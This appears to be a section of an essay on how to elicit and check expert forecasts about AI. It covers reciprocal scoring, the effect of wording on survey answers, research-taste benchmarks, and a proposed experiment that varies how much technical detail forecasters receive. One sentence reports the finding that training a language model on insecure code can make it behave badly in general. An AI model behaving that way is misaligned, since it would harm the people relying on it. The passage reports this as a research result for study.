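### Predicting other forecasters

Rewarding forecasters based on the outcome is of little use if the outcome is decades away or is a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to collect the reward. Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring* for such questions. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two groups that answer the same questions independently of each other. Each forecaster's reward depends on how close her answer is to the other group's median.

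This could encourage accuracy because each forecaster expects the others to look for the truth. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a *Schelling point*, an answer people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters rewarded only for giving the same answer could settle on a wrong one. Karger and colleagues imagine three such forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them could gain by giving a different answer from the other two. Karger and colleagues show that the forecasters will settle on the careful answer if they know that at least one of them will always do the work, and if they expect careful work to lead everyone to the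 same figure.

They also tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast questions with checkable answers. Those with reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than people who had no reward for accuracy. Lehmann objects that the participants were predicting a team of superforecasters, whom they could expect to know more than they did, rather than each other. Giving an honest best guess is sensible in that situation, but it may not be when two groups of equally informed experts predict each other.

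Reciprocal scoring can also penalise an expert for knowing something others don't. Suppose an engineer knows that a promising training method has failed at her company. She thinks AI systems have a 30 per cent chance of reaching a certain score next year, but expects the other group, which hasn't heard about the failure, to give a median of 60 per cent. With the Brier score, she would expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 30 per cent and 0.30 for reporting 60, so honesty is better. With reciprocal scoring based on squared distance from the other group's median, she would expect a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 30 per cent and none for reporting 60.

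Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a fact, the chance that a team of 50 misses it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5 per cent. Such a team would probably find an obscure newspaper article, but it is much less likely to discover an AI company's secrets. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance, the team misses the fact 95 per cent of the time. Someone who does discover it must also convince enough teammates to move the median. Reciprocal scoring therefore discourages experts from using details that few others know, which makes it a poor way to find out whether technical detail helps.

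Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also predicted each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for those who did it worst. For experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. Perhaps people who understand others' arguments come to see less risk. Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, so those with typical opinions tend to predict others well. If most participants gave low estimates, those who also gave low estimates would tend to predict others well even if the risk was actually high.

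Other methods are designed to reward opinions outside the majority. With the Bayesian truth serum, respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and answers that are more common than predicted score higher. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for eliciting beliefs without checking the truth and found the evidence too weak to recommend any of them for practical use yet. Respondents rarely understand the rules, and in most tests of the truth serum, researchers simply told them that honesty would earn them the most. That claim tended to make answers more accurate, but it may not be true. In a 2014 experiment with a simpler method, people who could see how the payments worked soon learned to coordinate on false answers and were less truthful than people who received a fixed fee.

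Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose supplementing scores based on outcomes with measures such as reciprocal scoring. In AI forecasting, researchers could use reciprocal scoring for questions about 2050 and check the same experts' accuracy on questions about next year.

### How wording changes experts' answers

Reward schemes don't help much if the answer depends on how someone asks the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, measured the effect of wording in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the researchers gave the probability that this would be possible within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until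 the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent.

Someone with consistent beliefs should give equivalent answers to both versions. But the researchers put the 50 per cent point 34 years away when the survey gave them the years, and 17 years away when it gave them the probabilities. Technical knowledge can't explain this gap, since Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random. The 17-year gap is also larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period of rapid progress.

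Forecasts differed even more when respondents were asked about occupations instead of tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ so much. The question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, while the question about occupations followed others about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Asking about occupations instead of tasks may therefore explain only part of the 69-year gap.

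Researchers who compare experts with superforecasters need to give both groups identical questions, or they could mistake an effect of wording for a difference in knowledge. Asking two versions of each question also gives them a rough idea of how much to trust an answer.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had similar trouble when it asked computer scientists about existing AI systems. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe its project on AI and the future of skills, in which the OECD asked these scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests designed for people, including adult literacy and numeracy tests.

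In a 2016 pilot, the experts answered yes, no or maybe to whether a team with one year and $1 million could adapt current techniques to answer each question. The OECD reused these instructions in 2021 and found that the experts interpreted them differently. Some considered whether a system could answer those particular questions. Others treated the questions as samples of a broad ability, which is a much harder standard. Some also thought $1 million was unrealistic.

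The OECD gave the experts a description of each test, along with example questions, and in some studies had them sketch a suitable AI system before giving their ratings. It also used a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. After the first round, the experts met online for three hours. Many said there that they would change their ratings, but none went back to the survey to do so.

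Their ratings still varied considerably. In the 2021 study, the experts gave different numeracy ratings, although their written comments and discussion showed that they largely agreed about what AI could do. This shows a risk of collecting judgements without reasons, because the ratings alone suggested that the experts disagreed about AI's abilities when they mostly disagreed about the task.

Recruiting was also difficult. For one study, the OECD approached about 170 experienced experts and got 18 completed surveys. Offering some of them €800 helped far more than offering co-authorship of a report.

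The experts kept referring to benchmark results in their judgements, and the OECD eventually decided to use such results directly. This suggests that the experts' technical knowledge mattered less than knowing which results existed and what they meant. But the project mainly asked about current abilities, for which test results are the obvious evidence, so experts might use other knowledge when they forecast future systems.

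### Preferences between research ideas

Several projects in 2026 asked researchers which ideas they prefer, usually to test whether AI systems have good "research taste". Most of the projects don't check whether the preferred ideas succeed, although the answers look like forecasts of which idea will.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, stated their confidence, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

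Baig and colleagues then measured how often a researcher's preference matched those of researchers outside the discussion. Before the discussion, preferences matched 53 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Afterwards, they matched 68 per cent of the time when researchers were strongly confident, but 49 per cent of the time across all levels of confidence. The discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it seems to have helped identify judgements that deserved confidence.

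For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. On the resulting 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers agree 77 per cent of the time, while the best AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that this result doesn't show that models are worse than individual researchers, because only the researchers had discussed their judgements. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

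Two researchers who agree on 77 per cent of pairs may each be more or less than 77 per cent accurate. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that each researcher identifies it with probability *p* and makes mistakes independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 77 per cent of the time, *p* must be about 0.87. But if both prefer proposals that resemble recent famous papers, they could agree 77 per cent of the time while being right only half the time.

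The researchers tested by Wen and colleagues shared some opinions about what makes an idea work, but their majority vote did no better than chance. Researchers who have similar training and read the same papers can easily make the same mistakes.

Baig and colleagues use agreement because nobody knows which safety proposals are better, and carrying them out might not show which are. Many of the proposals concern risks from future systems, so their results can't be measured yet. Agreement can still be useful for predicting researchers' opinions, for example to save them from reading hundreds of weak proposals.

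Other projects use different proxies for success. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares a model's proposals with the papers a research community later wrote. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gives models 80 choices between a direction recommended by a paper's authors and one taken from a similar paper. In *TIGER* (2026), researchers rate candidate ideas, and a separate model learns each researcher's preferences, much as in judgemental bootstrapping. A model could score perfectly on any of these and still favour ideas that fail, because communities, authors and researchers can all be wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this by using measured experimental results, but that is possible only when a research problem has a clear score.

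### Can anyone check a judgement without reasons?

A government that receives only a number can't tell whether the expert misread the question, relied on an old result or knew something important. It also can't explain to the public why it acted on the number. The OECD's numeracy ratings and TASTE both show this problem. When Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions, they attributed 17 per cent of the disagreements to someone misreading the proposal and 9 per cent to someone not knowing about earlier work.

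To keep explanations from altering the original judgement, organisers can lock an expert's probability before asking for her reasons. If writing the explanation changes her mind, she can enter a second forecast. Scoring both forecasts shows whether explaining tends to help. Her account may still be a plausible story invented afterwards, but a reader can use it to spot a misunderstood question or an outdated fact.

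Locking forecasts doesn't fully work if experts expect to have to defend them, because they may choose forecasts that are easy to defend. Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting all the forecasts first, then asking for explanations of only a few, chosen at random.

Some checks don't require experts to explain their forecasts. An expert who gives a model a 40 per cent chance of scoring above 70 and a 50 per cent chance of scoring above 80 has made a mistake, whatever her reasons. Organisers can also repeat a few questions to see how much her answers vary, and compare her past forecasts with what happened. These checks can show that an expert is unreliable, but not why, so someone who wants to correct her forecast will still have to ask for her reasons.

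For reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues recommend asking for reasons earlier. To discourage laziness, they suggest requiring forecasters to contribute to their team's discussions and having judges evaluate written rationales. This seems sensible when forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. If the outcome will be known within months, scoring forecasts against it can discourage carelessness by itself, and forecasters need not explain their reasoning until their forecasts are locked.

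## How would one test AI experts directly?

An information ablation, which gives some experts more technical detail than others, would directly measure how much that detail adds to their accuracy. This design is a proposal that combines parts of existing studies. The closest precedent comes from economics.

### Who can predict an experiment on motivation?

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point each time. The workers received one of 18 versions of the instructions, which differed in essentially one paragraph. Some versions offered money for points, and others tried non-financial motivators such as comparison with other workers. (The figures here are from the 2017 manuscript.)

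The forecasters were 208 academic experts, 147 PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers. They saw the average scores for three versions and predicted those for the other 15. To prevent leaks, DellaVigna and Pope did not look at the full results until the experts had answered.

The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and beat 96 per cent of the individual experts. But no measure of expertise predicted which experts would do well, including citations, field, experience with the online platform and having published on the topic. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors.

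Experts came closer to the actual scores than undergraduates, business students or online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 versions. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the experts'. Many online workers guessed too low for every version, perhaps because the sliders started on the left. An AI experiment should therefore score both the forecast numbers and the ranking. Scoring only the numbers could make familiarity with a benchmark's usual scores look like insight into which system is better.

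DellaVigna and Pope gave all forecasters the same description, so they didn't test whether detail improves forecasts, and pressing keys doesn't involve much technical detail anyway. Their follow-up, *Stability of Experimental Results* (2022), found that experts' forecasts were not very informative about how results change when the design changes. That is a little discouraging for AI experts who must judge whether a method that works in a small model will work in a large one, though the tasks have little in common.

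The nearest AI studies also gave everyone the same information, and each involved a single finding. In one, 88 experts forecast the result of Becker and colleagues' trial of coding tools. The other concerned the discovery that training a language model on insecure code can make it behave badly in general. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the researchers who discovered this had surveyed experts before publishing, and that the result was highly unexpected.

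In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared people with the language model GPT-4o on 100 AI-related events. Both read identical packets of evidence. People answered 73.0 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5 per cent correctly. But no group of people answered without the packet, so we can't tell how much it helped them.

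### The proposed experiment

Each question would ask about two systems from the same developer. Forecasters would give the probability that the first will outscore the second on a named benchmark, and would also forecast both scores. They would all see three earlier systems' results on the benchmark, so that nobody does badly merely because its scale is unfamiliar. Researchers would randomly assign each forecaster to one of three levels of disclosure.

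| Level | What the forecaster reads about each system |
|---|---|
| Coarse | Type, training compute and date |
| Intermediate | The same, plus training data and training method |
| Full | The whole technical description, without results |

The developer's name stays hidden at every level. An expert may guess it from the full description, but she can't work out from the name alone which of the developer's two systems is better.

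In the studies by Slovic and Oskamp, people's early answers may have influenced their later ones. Assigning different people to different levels prevents this. It also avoids the problem that an expert who forecasts repeatedly may change her answer only because she thinks the researchers expect it.

A second arm would let each expert start at the coarse level and revise her forecast as she receives more detail. Comparing each expert's forecasts with her own earlier ones removes differences in talent, so this arm needs fewer forecasts. If experts who receive the full description in stages are less accurate than those who read it all at once, answering early probably made their final forecasts worse.

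Experts at the coarse level still know a lot about AI. The difference between the coarse and full levels therefore measures the value of details about a particular system, rather than the value of being an expert. Other groups are needed to measure the latter:

- *Technically trained non-specialists*, such as physicists who program but have never trained a language model. If they gain as much from the full description as AI experts do, the detail is useful but specialist knowledge isn't needed to use it.
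- *Superforecasters*, who show how far forecasting skill can go with the same facts.
- *A regression on coarse features*, fitted only to systems older than those in the test, to show whether adding the experts' forecasts improves its predictions.

Researchers would also ask a random half of the people at each level to write down their reasons before forecasting. The other half would forecast first, and the researchers would lock their answers. Both halves should have to spend the same minimum time on each question, because otherwise any benefit of writing reasons might come from thinking for longer.

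A small extra group could receive the wrong details, taken from another system of the same type and scale. *Predictive Credit* (2026) uses a similar control for explanations written by AI research agents, giving forecasters either the matching explanation or a "donor" one. If forecasters are as accurate with the wrong details as with the right ones, the benefit of a long description comes from something other than its content, such as more careful reading. If they become less accurate than people given only the coarse description, they are relying on the details.

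Becker and colleagues paid experts less for larger errors, but never less than zero, and acknowledged that this floor made their scoring rule improper. Once an error is large enough to reduce the payment to zero, a larger error doesn't reduce it further, so forecasters have less reason to allow for extreme outcomes. Paying $50 × (1 − Brier score) avoids this problem because the Brier score never exceeds 1.

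### Experts who recognise a system

An expert who recognises a system may remember its score. This would make technical detail seem more useful than it is, because systems are easier to recognise from a full description than from three facts. Suppose experts given only the three coarse facts are right 55 per cent of the time, and the full description helps them only by letting them recognise systems. If they recognise one pair in nine and remember the result, their accuracy rises to 60 per cent.

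The usual remedy is to ask forecasters whether they know the case and exclude it if they do. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) did this with neuroscience experts after every question. Wu and colleagues told participants to skip events they recognised, but concede that some familiarity may have remained. If participants were right 60 per cent of the time on unfamiliar events, remembering a third of the events would explain their score of 73 per cent.

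Excluding recognised cases would remove more systems at the full level of detail, especially famous ones, so the levels would no longer cover the same cases. It would be better to have a separate group of experts try to name each system from its full description before the experiment, and then drop the systems they identify from every level.

Short descriptions probably reveal little about whose work they describe. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), machine-learning researchers read the titles and abstracts of papers and judged which of five people had written each one. They ranked the true author first 11 per cent of the time, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. A full technical description reveals more, because an exact number of layers or training tokens may match only one well-known model.

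### Hiding the results but keeping the facts

Researchers could round such numbers, but this might remove something an expert needs. Hiding names is safer. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), masking the names of methods and frameworks in research proposals changed language models' judgements by only about one percentage point. People might react differently, and the test did not measure the effect of making technical facts less precise.

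The opposite risk is that a description reveals the result. Someone who knows which system won may unintentionally describe its method more favourably. Park and colleagues used descriptions written by a language model that also had access to the scores.

The best protection is to use documents written before anyone knew the result. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) records which version of each study's documents the forecasters received and what information it contained. This was often the first version entered in a public registry. For two studies, the researchers had to remove the main experiment's statistics from the documents, so they repeated their analysis without those two studies.

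AI papers rarely have a registry entry, but researchers can show experts a version that stops before the results. For *AblationBench* (2025), 15 PhD students in machine learning chose papers that had been cut off after the method section and planned experiments for them. A forecasting study would also have to remove the abstract and introduction, where authors usually announce their results.

### Past, unpublished and future cases

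Published systems are the easiest to collect, but most are successes, like the published ideas in the study by Wen and colleagues. Companies seldom release models that turned out badly. Wu and colleagues took many of their AI events from lists of top papers and from papers with many votes and citations. DellaVigna and Pope avoided this problem by running and reporting all 18 versions themselves.

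| | Published past systems | Unpublished experiments | Future systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts recognise the case | Often | Rarely, except insiders | Cannot know the result unless they are insiders |
| Description reveals the result | Likely if written afterwards | Unlikely if the original plan survives | Impossible before the run |
| Too many successes | Yes | No, if every run counts | No, if every planned run takes place |
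| Wait for results | None | None | Weeks to years |

Unpublished experiments are the best test material overall. Jaffe and Sherburn already have descriptions and scores for the experiments in TasteVal, and they keep the tasks secret so that no solutions circulate online. They could show some of these experiments to human experts who did not take part. The experiments are small, though, so the results might not apply to large training runs. Companies have records of larger runs, including failures, but would have to agree to share them.

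Experts can't recognise a system that doesn't exist yet, so a test could ask them to forecast the results of future systems, provided those results arrive soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts can't have a track record at predicting artificial general intelligence, which makes their calibration on it hard to judge. Questions about nearer events can resolve quickly. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues asked language models when the best score would reach 83 per cent. It reached that level in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

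*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a study that took less than seven weeks from first registration to results. The researchers registered predictions about OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking on 6 March 2026, before its release. They revised the predictions on 20 April, after the release but before they first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. They later found mistakes in their registered figures and reported the initial, revised and corrected results together.

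The full level is hard to test on future systems because developers usually publish a technical description and the results at the same time. A developer would have to give outside experts the description in confidence before release.

Some planned experiments also never happen. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) lists 213 forecasts that its researchers wrote about their own AI experiments, nearly all before the runs started. Of these, 110 came true, 75 did not, and 28 could not be scored, often because the planned run never took place. The unscored forecasts may not be a random sample. If researchers cancel a second round because the first went badly, the remaining cases again contain too many successes.

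A sensible compromise would be to use mostly unpublished experiments, with a smaller set of future systems to check whether the findings also hold for large models.

### How many forecasts are needed

Suppose experts at the coarse level are right 55 per cent of the time, and researchers want to detect a rise to 60 per cent at the full level. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a rise if it exists (80 per cent power), and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The number of independent forecasts needed at each level is

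$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.55\times0.45+0.60\times0.40)}{(0.60-0.55)^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The bracket on the right of the numerator is the variance of right-or-wrong answers at the two accuracy levels. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, detecting a rise of 2.5 points instead of 5 would take about four times as many forecasts.

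Experts tend to be right or wrong together about the same pair, so their forecasts aren't independent. If *m* experts at each level judge every pair, and their errors on a pair have correlation *ρ*, the test needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many forecasts as independent forecasts would require. The table uses *ρ* = 0.2, roughly the value implied by the agreement among experts in the study by Wen and colleagues.

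| Experts per pair at each level | Forecasts at each level | Different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| 5 | 2,754 | 551 |
| 10 | 4,284 | 428 |
| 20 | 7,344 | 367 |

The test needs at least 0.2 × 1,530, or about 306, pairs however many experts take part, far more than the 45 that Wen and colleagues used. These figures are somewhat too high if the same pairs appear at every level, because a pair that is hard for everyone lowers accuracy at all three levels. But one misleading detail could still fool many experts at the full level.

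Testing all three levels with five experts per pair and nine minutes per forecast would take about 1,240 hours of experts' time. If each expert made 20 forecasts, the study would need more than 400 experts, about twice as many as DellaVigna and Pope had for a survey designed to take 15 minutes. Some answers will also be unusable. *AblationBench* excluded five of its 15 students because their answers showed no clear understanding of the task or the paper.

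The arm in which experts revise their forecasts needs a smaller sample. Suppose the added detail turns 15 per cent of forecasts from wrong to right and 10 per cent from right to wrong. The gain is again 5 points, but about 780 independent pairs of before-and-after forecasts would be enough to detect it. Scoring probabilities instead of right and wrong answers should reduce the required sample further.

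Testing whether written reasons change the value of detail requires four times as many forecasts as the main question. To detect that detail adds 5 points more when experts don't have to give reasons first, researchers would need about 6,120 independent forecasts at each of the two levels they compare. A first study could reasonably treat this test as exploratory.

### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

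Before collecting forecasts, researchers should publish how they will interpret each possible result, including the smallest gain they would consider useful, such as 5 points. With 1,530 independent forecasts at each level, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 3.5 points either way.

- *Favouring coarse features.* The interval lies entirely below 5 points, and adding experts' full-level forecasts to the regression doesn't improve it noticeably. An observed gain of 1 point would meet the first condition, since the interval would run from −2.5 to 4.5.
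- *Favouring technical detail.* The interval lies entirely above zero, the experts' forecasts improve the regression, and the gain remains after researchers drop every system that anyone recognised. An observed gain of 4 points would meet the first condition, though it wouldn't show that the true gain is as large as 5.
- *Favouring neither.* The interval includes both zero and 5 points, as it would with an observed gain of 3. The result is also inconclusive if the experts and the regression all do little better than chance, because the outcomes may depend mostly on luck in training. Repeating some of the runs would help show whether they do.

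If experts improve with the intermediate description but not with the full one, future exercises should describe only the data and training method. If the full description improves a statistical model's predictions but not the experts', it would be better to ask the experts which features matter and combine those features with a formula.
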